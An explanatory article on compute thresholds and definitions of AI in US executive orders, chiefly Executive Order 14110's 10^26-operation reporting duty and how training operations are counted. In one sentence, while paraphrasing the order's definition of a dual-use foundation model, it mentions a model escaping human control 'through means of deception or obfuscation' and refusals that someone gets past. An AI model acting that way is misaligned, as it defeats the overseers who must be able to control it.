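# Compute thresholds and operation counts as definitions of AI in US executive orders

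## How a US executive order came to count arithmetic operations

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 required private companies to report to the federal government on any AI model that took computers at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to produce. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His own order on the most advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, uses a classified test of what a model can do instead of an operation count.

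A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty applies. A model's training compute is the number of operations that go into making it.

### What a President can order without Congress

An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to the departments under him. Richards's introduction for Congress, *Executive Orders* (2021), treats the power to issue such orders as an accepted part of the office, although the Constitution does not address them and no statute grants a general power to make them. But an order has the force of law only if the President is using a power that the Constitution gives him or that Congress has delegated to him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014). So a President who wants private companies to hand over information has to find a statute that already lets him ask for it.

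Biden used two, and both appear in the official text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). For the reports on large models he relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the time of the Korean War that gives the President powers over industry for the national defense. For a separate set of duties, on American cloud companies that rent out computers to foreign customers, he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a President further powers once he has declared a national emergency. (The emergency in question, over malicious hacking, dated from 2015.)

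An executive order lets a President with the right statutory authority act quickly, without waiting for Congress to pass a law or an agency to complete its rulemaking process, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* explains. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring the reports. But a later President can generally undo the order by signing another. beSpacific, a legal research site, quotes Richards's summary that executive orders can be "flexible and powerful" but also "impermanent". Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated.

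### Why the duty needed a test of who is covered

The order used the term "dual-use foundation models" for the models that worried the White House. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and is useful across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

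This wording describes the worry reasonably clearly, but a company's lawyers could not apply it on its own, because it does not define how high a level of performance counts as high or how easy counts as easy. The White House also wanted to hear about "ongoing or planned" training, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a law article, argues for such thresholds on the grounds that training compute is objective and quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Developers can make that estimate because they have to plan their computing in advance and pay for it. Computing on the scale of the leading models also costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialized hardware. The article assumes that more compute generally means better performance, "with occasional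 surprising leaps". It also recommends adding thresholds to existing proposals that refer only to "advanced systems" or "systems with dangerous capabilities", arguing that a number would clarify the scope for developers who must otherwise guess whether they have such a system.

The obvious alternative was to test models for danger directly. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a September 2024 Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News, reported that researchers had tests of puzzle-solving, logical reasoning and how well a model predicts text. But they had no easy way to tell from the results which models were capable enough, across enough tasks, to endanger the public. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, supported using the operation count but described it to AP as only "sort of the best thing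 we have along those lines".

### Training, parameters and powers of ten

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, together with a procedure for combining them with an input to get an output. The numbers are called parameters, or "model weights" in the order. They start out more or less random, and during training a computer adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are good.

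A toy example shows where the arithmetic comes from. Suppose a model has two parameters, a = 2 and b = 1, and turns an input x into a × x + b. In one training example, an input of 3 should give 10. The model gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which takes one multiplication and one addition. Subtracting 7 from 10 shows that the answer is 3 too low. The computer then raises b by a tenth of that error, from 1 to 1.3, and raises a by a tenth of the error times the input, from 2 to 2.9. Engineers choose the fraction, here a tenth. With the new parameters, the model gives 2.9 × 3 + 1.3 = 10.

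The adjustment took eight operations: two for the answer, one for the error, two to change b and three to change a. Real training requires many adjustments. The models that concerned the White House have tens of billions of parameters or more, and developers train them on enormous collections of text, so training takes far more operations, though the kind of work is much the same. Most of it, Aguirre told AP, is "just multiplying big tables of numbers together".

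Totals this large are easier to handle as powers of ten. The small raised number (written here after a caret, as in 10^26) counts the zeros, so raising it by one multiplies the total by ten. Totals that look similar in this notation can therefore be far apart, as with 10^26, which is a thousand times 10^23. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25, which is a tenth of 10^26 and therefore stricter. A person doing one operation per second on a pocket calculator would need about 3 × 10^18 years to reach 10^26, more than 200 million times the age of the universe.

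Even people who know the subject well, or their transcribers, get these numbers wrong. In the ABC News copy, Aguirre says that a model does such sums "ten trillion times or a hundred trillion times". A hundred trillion is 10^14, a trillion times smaller than the order's figure of 10^26. A second "trillion" probably dropped out between the interview and publication, since a hundred trillion trillion is exactly 10^26 and ten trillion trillion is the European figure.

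### An amount and a speed

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, in which the decimal point can move so that very large and very small values fit in the same space. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The order's thresholds also included integer operations, which are operations on whole numbers.

FLOP measures an amount of computing work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine does it. Multiplying the speed by the time gives the amount, just as multiplying kilometers per hour by hours gives kilometers. A group of machines running at 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A group a hundred times slower reaches the same total in a little over three years. The resulting models have the same training compute,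 so a threshold on total operations applies to both in the same way, regardless of the machines used.

"Flops" can be the plural of "flop", a floating-point operation, or the abbreviation of "floating-point operations per second", and people use it for both. The order's threshold is a total number of operations, but an AP story reported it as a rate. In the version ABC News published, companies must report a model trained on "10 to the 26th floating-point operations per second", which the next paragraph explains as 100 septillion "calculations each second". The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, published the same "per second" wording. The story also describes the threshold in the European law as a rate, although it is a total too.

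Taken literally, AP's version would be a different and unusable rule. A speed doesn't measure how much training a model has had, since the machines might have run for a minute or a year. A machine doing 10^26 operations per second would also be a million times faster than the computing clusters that the White House wanted reported, and would reach the order's training threshold in one second. The copy of the story on Tulane University's website doesn't have the mistake. It gives the figure as "10 to the 26th floating-point operations" and describes the septillion calculations as those needed "to train AI systems". AP probably corrected the text at some point.

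### Section 4.2 and its three numbers

Section 4.2 has two groups of duties. In subsection (a), the group based on the Defense Production Act, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models to report their training plans, the results of safety tests and how the finished weights would be protected. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential "large-scale computing cluster", a set of machines joined to work on one job, had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

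Subsection (b) contains the thresholds. Biden left it to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to settle the technical conditions that would bring a model or a cluster under these duties, and to update them regularly. The figures in the White House text were to apply in the meantime:

| What had to be reported | Threshold in the official text | What it measures |
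|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training | An amount |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations in training | An amount |
| A cluster in a single data center, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second | A speed |

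Only the third number is a rate per second, which may be why some accounts mistakenly add "per second" to the first. The raised exponents also often disappear when the official text is copied as plain text, so the thresholds appear as 1026, 1023 and 1020 instead of 10²⁶, 10²³ and 10²⁰.

The rest of section 4.2 dealt with cloud companies. The Secretary of Commerce was to propose regulations requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Biden again supplied a provisional test, under which a model qualified only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the kind in the table.

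### The orders and their dates

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as item (ggg) of 78. Trump confirmed the revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, which the White House sent with the text of the revoking order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same order number and date. Papers on the subject sometimes attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but that order dates from 23 January, three days after the revocation.

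Citing Executive Order 14179 as the order that revoked Biden's AI order is an understandable mistake. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" pursuant to Executive Order 14179.

- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs Executive Order 14110. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) follows on 1 November.
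- **September 2024.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, proposes a rule to put the reporting duties on a regular footing.
- **20 January 2025.** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148.
- **2 June 2026.** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), with its classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for developers.
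- **29 September 2026.** Trump signs Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It has federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and, as the attorney Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains, leaves the statutory definition of AI as it was.

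## What "artificial intelligence" and "AI model" mean in the orders

Biden's thresholds applied to models. Executive Order 14110 defines a dual-use foundation model as a kind of AI model, an AI model as a component that implements AI, and AI by reference to a statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The statutory definition has outlasted the thresholds. Trump adopted it in section 3 of Executive Order 14179, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, and again in Executive Order 14434.

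### The statute, element by element

Congress wrote the definition for a law about research. It opens the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, which has been in force since January 2021 and covers an advisory committee, research institutes and programs at bodies such as the National Science Foundation. A wide definition does little harm there because, at worst, an agency counts too many projects as AI research.

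The first sentence defines AI as a "machine-based system" able to make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for "a given set of human-defined objectives", where those outputs influence "real or virtual environments". These conditions are easy to satisfy. Almost any computer running a program is a machine-based system, and any one of the three outputs is enough. The objectives have to come from people, but Congress didn't specify whether that means the developer who chose what the system should learn or the user who types in a request. Indirect influence presumably counts, since most predictions affect the world only through people who read them and act on them, and Congress put predictions first in its list.

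The second sentence is more demanding. It says AI systems use inputs from machines and people to (A) perceive real and virtual environments; (B) "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner"; and (C) formulate "options for information or action" by "model inference", which means drawing conclusions from the model. "And" joins the three, so a system must do all of them, if the sentence is a requirement at all.

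The main uncertainty in the definition is whether its second sentence adds requirements to the first. A lawyer could treat the second sentence as a description of how AI systems usually work, because the word "means" belongs to the first sentence, which is complete on its own. On that reading, a thermostat is AI. But courts generally try to give every part of a statute some effect, and the second sentence would have very little if it excluded nothing. If it does add requirements, a thermostat probably isn't AI.

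Part (B) does not require a system to learn. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room by following rules its programmers wrote builds a model from what it senses, even if its mapping never improves. In the same section, Congress defined machine learning more narrowly, as an "application of artificial intelligence" in which systems improve from data or experience "without being explicitly programmed".

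### Seven hard examples

All seven examples below satisfy the first sentence of the definition, so that sentence alone would make them all AI. The thermostat decides when to switch on the heating, and the chess engine decides on a move. The others make predictions, though the language model predicts only the next word. The table therefore covers only the second sentence. Its entries are inferences from the wording, not rulings by a court or an agency.

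| Example | (A) Perceives an environment | (B) Builds a model from it automatically | (C) Uses that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic thermostat | Meets: senses the temperature | Fails: compares a reading with a fixed number | Fails: has no model |
| Spreadsheet with a fitted line | Doubtful: a person types in the data | Meets: calculates the line from the data | Meets: reads a forecast off the line |
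| Credit score | Doubtful: lenders send in records | Meets, if a computer fitted the formula to past borrowers | Meets, on the same condition |
| Chess engine with hand-written rules | Meets: takes in a virtual board | Doubtful: programmers supplied the rules | Doubtful: depends on (B) |
| Physics-based weather simulation | Meets: takes in satellite and station readings | Doubtful: scientists supplied the equations | Doubtful: depends on (B) |
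| Weather model learned from data | Meets: takes in similar readings | Meets: learns patterns from past weather | Meets: forecasts from those patterns |
| Large language model | Doubtful: takes in text | Meets: training turns text into parameters | Meets: produces text from them |

The thermostat is the clearest example of a device the definition excludes, but a little extra software would bring it within the definition. A thermostat that records how quickly the house warms up, and uses the record to decide when to start the heating, meets all three parts of the definition.

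The spreadsheet is a harder case. Fitting a line to last year's sales means adjusting the parameters a and b, as in the earlier toy example of training, and for the purposes of part (B) that is the same activity as training a language model. Any reading of "perceive" broad enough to cover a language model that handles only text also covers a spreadsheet that handles a column of typed figures, and a definition that left out language models would have been useless to the White House in 2023.

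Whether a credit score qualifies depends on where its formula came from. If a bank's staff agreed on the points among themselves, adding some for a steady job and subtracting some for a missed payment, the score fails part (B) because no machine abstracted anything. If a computer worked out the points from the records of past borrowers, the score passes, even though both versions could give the same customer the same number.

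The chess engine and the weather simulation are doubtful cases because it is unclear what counts as a model. In an older chess engine, programmers wrote the rules for judging a position (a rook is worth about five pawns, for example), and the engine searches ahead for moves that lead to good positions. The engine did not derive those rules from anything it perceived. But it does build a huge tree of possible continuations from the current position, which could be called a model. An engine that learned to judge positions from past games clearly meets part (B).

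The equations in a weather simulation also came from scientists. But before each run, a computer has to combine scattered readings into one consistent picture of the atmosphere. Meteorologists call this step "analysis", and it closely fits the wording of part (B). A court might well decide that Congress meant something else.

### From "AI model" to "dual-use foundation model"

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines an AI model as a part of an information system that "implements AI technology" and turns inputs into outputs by computation, statistics or machine learning. The list of techniques excludes almost nothing, because everything a computer does is computational, so only the phrase "implements AI technology" narrows the definition. The order does not define "AI technology" separately, so its meaning depends on the statute, which has its own uncertainties. The order defines "AI system"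 more broadly, to include any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI". A car with one machine-learning component for reading road signs would be an AI system, and the component would be the AI model.

"Dual-use foundation model" is a far narrower term. In addition to the broad data, the tens of billions of parameters and the dangerous abilities, such a model "generally uses self-supervision", which means it learns from unlabeled data, for instance by guessing the next word of a text and checking the guess against the real one. Besides biological weapons and hacking, Biden gave a third example of danger, a model that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens still qualifies if it could help a non-expert make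 a weapon once somebody got past the refusals.

Of the seven examples, only the language model could meet this definition, and only if it is large. The learned weather model does not meet it because its data are about the weather, it is useful for little else, and forecasting does not pose a serious risk to security.

In *On the Executive Order*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this definition mostly excellent. He liked the words "could be easily modified to exhibit" because they stop a company from avoiding the definition with a superficial change. His one substantive objection was to the minimum size. He took "tens of billions" to mean at least 20 billion parameters and wondered how many models would now appear with 19 billion, just under that limit. He also thought a model with 13 billion might one day be dangerous enough to include.

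### "Any model that was trained"

The narrow definition may not have controlled the reporting duty. In section 4.2(a), Biden placed the duty on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". In section 4.2(b), he applied it for the time being to "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold contains neither of the defined terms, and the order doesn't define "model" on its own. It is therefore unclear whether a company had to report a model that exceeded the threshold but plainly wasn't dual-use.

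There is a good case that the compute threshold did not extend the reporting duties beyond potential dual-use foundation models. Subsection (b) sets technical conditions for the duties in subsection (a), which concern the training, weights and safety tests of dual-use foundation models. A company with an enormous weather model would have had nothing to report. On this view, the threshold gives meaning to the word "potential" by covering models that might turn out to be dangerous but cannot yet be tested.

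The wording of subsection (b) supports the opposite reading. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require compliance for any model above the threshold, with no further condition. Subsection (c), on cloud companies, refers to "a large AI model", so the drafters could be more specific when they chose to be. The lower threshold for biological models is stronger evidence. A model trained primarily on DNA sequences has hardly learned from "broad data", and few such models are useful across a wide range of contexts. If they also had to meet the full definition, the threshold of 10^23 would have applied to almost no models.

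The broad reading is therefore more natural, at least for biological models. For general models, the choice mattered little in practice in 2023, since anyone using 10^26 operations was very likely building a large general model. Mowshowitz used both readings without noting the difference. In his summary, anyone who trains a model with 10^26 operations must report it. In his commentary on section 4.2, the reporting requirement applies to models with at least 20 billion parameters and plausible dangerous capabilities.

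Even on the broad reading, "trained" excludes basic thermostats, chess engines with hand-written rules and physics-based weather simulations, however long they run. This matters for the later claim that the order regulated mathematics. The fitted line and the credit score are harder to exclude, because fitting a formula to data is a simple kind of training. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software whom Mowshowitz quotes, imagined bank compliance departments informing the government that "we do call FICO a 'model' and we have crunched on it". (FICO is the company behind the best-known American credit scores.) A bank's lawyers could not have said with much confidence from the definitions whether FICO's model was covered, but they could easily have ruled it out using the threshold, because a credit score takes nowhere near 10^26 operations to produce.

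### Too broad and too narrow

Mowshowitz criticized the definition of AI itself much more harshly. He thought the drafters had done most of the order competently, but called the definition their "big mistake". He found it too broad, asking whether it applies to an automated toilet flusher, and also too narrow, because a system might generate its own objectives instead of following human ones. He wasn't sure it covered DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

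The automatic toilet flusher is a similar case to the thermostat. It senses a person and decides to flush, so it satisfies the first sentence of the definition, but it fails part (B) because it builds no model. The objection succeeds only if the second sentence merely describes AI systems and sets no requirement.

The word "can" in the definition partly answers the worry about objectives, since a system that can pursue human-defined objectives remains AI even if it sometimes pursues others. Its developers will also normally have set the goal of its training. DALL-E is a better example for him, because a picture is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. But Biden's order defined "generative AI" as a class of AI models and listed images among their outputs, so Biden evidently considered image generators to be AI. That settles the matter for the order but not for the statute,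 which has no such provision.

Mowshowitz also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for a replacement, and graded the result above the official version. Under GPT-4's definition, a system is AI if it meets at least one of five criteria, such as forecasting, making choices and learning from data. Its objectives may come from people or from the system's own learning, which addresses the first gap he had found. But a single criterion is easy to meet, and the toilet flusher does so by sensing and acting on its surroundings. The definition also excludes systems that rely solely on "preprogrammed heuristics, simple statistical methods, or traditional databases". That would exclude the flusher, the thermostat and probably the fitted line. It might also exclude the old-fashioned chess engine, although chess was one of the classic problems of AI research for decades. The definition leaves open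 whether a credit score is a simple statistical method.

### The parts of the order without a number

A defender of the order can reply that a broad definition of AI does no harm where a numerical threshold limits what must be reported. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to report a thermostat, even if the definition covered one.

As an answer to the charge of excessive breadth, this works for section 4.2. It does nothing for the opposite charge. A number can remove systems from a category but cannot add any, so if the definition misses a dangerous system, no quantity of training compute brings it back. (The exception is the broad reading of "any model", which would bypass the definition of AI altogether.)

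Much of the order, however, did not use a compute threshold. *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the order as aimed primarily at more than twenty federal agencies, with requirements for how the government uses, evaluates and buys AI. A firm selling forecasting software to one of those agencies had a practical reason to ask whether a line fitted to data counts as AI, and an operation count could not settle the question.

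The breadth of the definition of AI mattered least in section 4.1, where Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for safe AI systems, with the aim of promoting "consensus industry standards". A thermostat maker who disagreed with the definition could have ignored the guidelines. The definition also hardly mattered in section 4.5, on labeling and detecting synthetic content, because the order defines such content as anything that algorithms have significantly modified or generated, "including by AI". A photo altered by an ordinary filter could therefore qualify even if the filter didn't use AI.

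The reply fails for section 4.3(a), on critical infrastructure. Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate the standards agency's AI risk framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, officials were to coordinate steps "to mandate such guidelines", or appropriate parts of them, through regulation or other action. An electric utility that predicts demand with a fitted line could then have faced a binding rule about AI, and no threshold would have excluded it. The utility would have had some protection, though not the kind the reply relies on, because the agency writing the rule needed its own legal authority and could have used its judgment to choose a narrower definition.

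### Executive Order 14434 and "Super Intelligence"

Trump's order renames AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in federal agencies' new correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that SI incorporates the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), and that federal law still covers the same technologies unless Congress amends the statutes. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The firm also warns of complications if federal language diverges from the "AI" used in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programs.

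*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes Trump as rebranding AI with an existing term of art. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Under the order, a credit score that a computer fitted to data on past borrowers counts as Super Intelligence if it previously counted as AI.

Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wiley expected him to build on his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. In that speech he stressed economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. These policy aims give little indication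 of whether the new definition would include a fitted line or a weather simulation.

The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. As of 5 December, neither Kratsios nor the White House appears to have published a proposal, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. On 29 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported, in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), that Trump said the term would become mandatory in the United States. His September order binds only the executive branch, and Congress has not changed the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) since enacting it in 2021.

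## What counts as an operation, and how a training run is measured

A threshold of 10^26 operations is only as precise as the definition of "operation". Executive Order 14110 defines an integer operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving only integers", and it defines a floating-point operation similarly, for floating-point numbers.

The word "assignment" makes these definitions broader than they look. In programming, an assignment stores a value under a name. To work out D = A × B + C, a computer multiplies, adds, and assigns the result to D. Read literally, the definition counts three operations, but an engineer would count two. A company that followed the order to the letter could have reported a total 50% higher than a competitor's for the same work, though probably none did. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes both kinds of operation as "basic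 arithmetic operations", which leaves out assignments and matches engineers' normal usage.

The definition also covers integer arithmetic that has nothing to do with learning, such as keeping track of which training example the computer has reached and working out where each number sits in memory. The usual counting methods ignore this bookkeeping. Including it would add little to the total, because a single instruction on a chip built for AI can start thousands of multiplications.

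### Precision, fused operations and skipped zeros

Computers can store numbers at different levels of precision. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, while a 64-bit number can take more than 10^19. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers needs far more circuitry than multiplying two 4-bit numbers, but the order has no rule for weighting operations differently, so each presumably counts as one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief*, on the grounds that the number of operations, whatever their precision, is the main driver of what a model can do. The European Commission also counts all operations equally in its 2025 guidelines for the AI Act.

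Under US export controls on chips, by contrast, BIS multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, as set out in a January 2025 rule (Federal Register, 2025). A chip reaches the control level of 4,800 at 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, makes more sense for training. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers still does the same multiplications on the same text and, if the switch goes well, gets a similar model. Weighting the count by bits would halve the total. The drawback of equal counting is that a cluster running twice as fast on 8-bit numbers reaches the threshold in half the time, but by then it has done the same amount of training.

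A fused multiply-add is a single instruction that computes A × B + C. BIS counted it as two operations in its proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), following industry convention. The order doesn't specify how to count it. Two is the more natural reading, since multiplying and adding are each a mathematical operation, but a company that counted instructions instead would have halved its total, putting a model at 1.5 × 10^26 below the threshold.

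Zeros cause a similar problem. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so some chips can skip the work if the zeros fall in a regular pattern. Engineers call this sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order, can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about twice that with sparsity. BIS specified "without sparsity" for the speed of computing clusters but added nothing about zeros to the threshold for training. The natural reading leaves out skipped multiplications, since they are hardly operations that anyone "used". The more likely error is to double the estimate by copying the higher speed from a datasheet.

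The word "or" in "integer or floating-point operations" leaves some doubt about whether to add the two kinds together. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 integer operations and 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The total exceeds 10^26, but neither count does alone. The White House surely intended them to be added. BIS removed the doubt by proposing a threshold in "computational operations", with integer and floating-point operations as examples.

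### Why integers are in the phrase

The order gives no reason for including integer operations, so any explanation is an inference. Developers in 2023 trained large models almost entirely with floating-point numbers, and a threshold that counted only floating-point operations would have covered the same companies.

The drafters most likely included integer operations to close a loophole before anyone used it. AI chips can also multiply small integers very quickly. If the threshold had covered only floating-point operations, a company that found a way to train with integers could have built a very large model and truthfully reported almost no FLOP. BIS's chip controls support this explanation, because their control level of 4,800 applies to both integer and floating-point speeds. The drafters may also just have followed export control practice.

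### Counting from the architecture

Nobody needs to watch every multiplication in a training run to count them. A developer can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text. Text models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

BIS derived the 6 in a technical note to its export rule. In the forward pass, the computer produces an output from each layer of the neural network. For a layer with N parameters, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2N operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to reduce the error. It uses another 2N operations to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and 2N more to calculate how much each input contributed, so that it can pass the error back to the previous layer. The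 total is 6N operations for each token, or 6ND for D tokens.

(BIS's example is a model with only one layer. Strictly, such a model has no earlier layer to pass the error back to, so it needs about 4N. The figure of 6N is right for the layers inside a deep network, which is where nearly all the parameters of a large model are.)

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

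6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is just under 40% of the order's threshold. A model with a trillion parameters would reach it after training on 16.7 trillion tokens, since 6 × 1 trillion × 16.7 trillion ≈ 10^26.

The rule omits some smaller groups of operations, such as those for comparing each token with the ones before it, which increase with the length of the passage. The Frontier Model Forum would accept any set of approximations that changes the total by less than 5%.

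A mixture-of-experts model needs an adjustment. Its developers divide much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. The other experts sit idle for that token and do no arithmetic. Only the active parameters therefore belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. With all of them it would give 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times too many. (The order's separate minimum of "tens of billions of parameters" presumably refers to all the parameters, since a dual-use foundation model has to *contain* that many.)

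### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed they achieve. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, performs about 4 × 10^19 operations per second at 40% utilization. It reaches 10^26 operations in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

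Utilization is the weak point of this estimate. If the true figure was 30%, the cluster performed only 7.5 × 10^25 operations in the same 29 days. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rougher method that multiplies chip-days by peak speed, with no allowance for time the chips spend waiting. By that method, the cluster passes 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. The forum suggests hardware-based estimates for initial assessments. A high estimate works well for that purpose, because a company that stays under the threshold even at peak speed doesn't need a more precise calculation.

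The Commission accepts either method, allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, and expects companies to document their assumptions. That tolerance is reasonable when a company is still planning a run, but it means that two honest estimates of the same model's compute can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

The methods can also give different counts when developers recompute results to save memory. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, raising the total from six to eight. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens, this raises the count from 7.8 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

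The forum and the Commission both exclude these repeated calculations because they save memory but don't add to what the model learns. The order's phrase "a quantity of computing power" suggests counting them, because the chips performed them. A company using the hardware method also has to know whether its utilization figure includes the repeated calculations.

### Which runs belong in the total

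Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

The order has no rule about which stages of training count, though this mattered little at first. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by writers at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, estimates that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Adding the later stages would have raised a total by about a tenth at most. But by 2025, according to the paper, the compute used to train models to reason was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training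 compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model.

The order's threshold applied to "any model that was trained using" enough operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning train the same model further, so their operations most naturally count toward the threshold. Epoch AI also reads the order as covering the sum of pre-training and everything after it. BIS's proposed definition of training expressly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, BIS applied the proposed reporting duty to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations rather than to the model's total. If each stage is a separate run, a company could use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning without conducting a reportable run. BIS probably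 meant companies to add the stages together, but it didn't say so in the proposal.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is clearer about which training counts. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. But legislators kept the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", so the questions about fused operations and repeated calculations remain.

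The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions of a model from the operation count because nothing from them ends up in the finished one. The Commission similarly excludes experiments that help only by teaching the developers something. But if a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the work before the save should count because it shaped the final parameters.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for another model to learn from. The Commission counts the operations used to produce it, unless the data is publicly accessible. The count includes discarded data, so if a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. The forum's guidance and SB 53 don't address synthetic data, and Epoch AI understands the order to have left it out. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pre-training budget,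 which Epoch AI describes as a relatively extreme case. The Commission does not count the operations used to train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

The widest disagreement concerns distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, training the student DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, so adding the teacher's training would multiply the student's total by more than thirty. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training. BIS counted it in some cases under its export rule, which restricted exports of the parameters of unpublished models at or above 10^26 operations. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, BIS counted the operations that generated the data. If that other model's parameters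 were also unpublished, BIS counted the operations used to train it as well.

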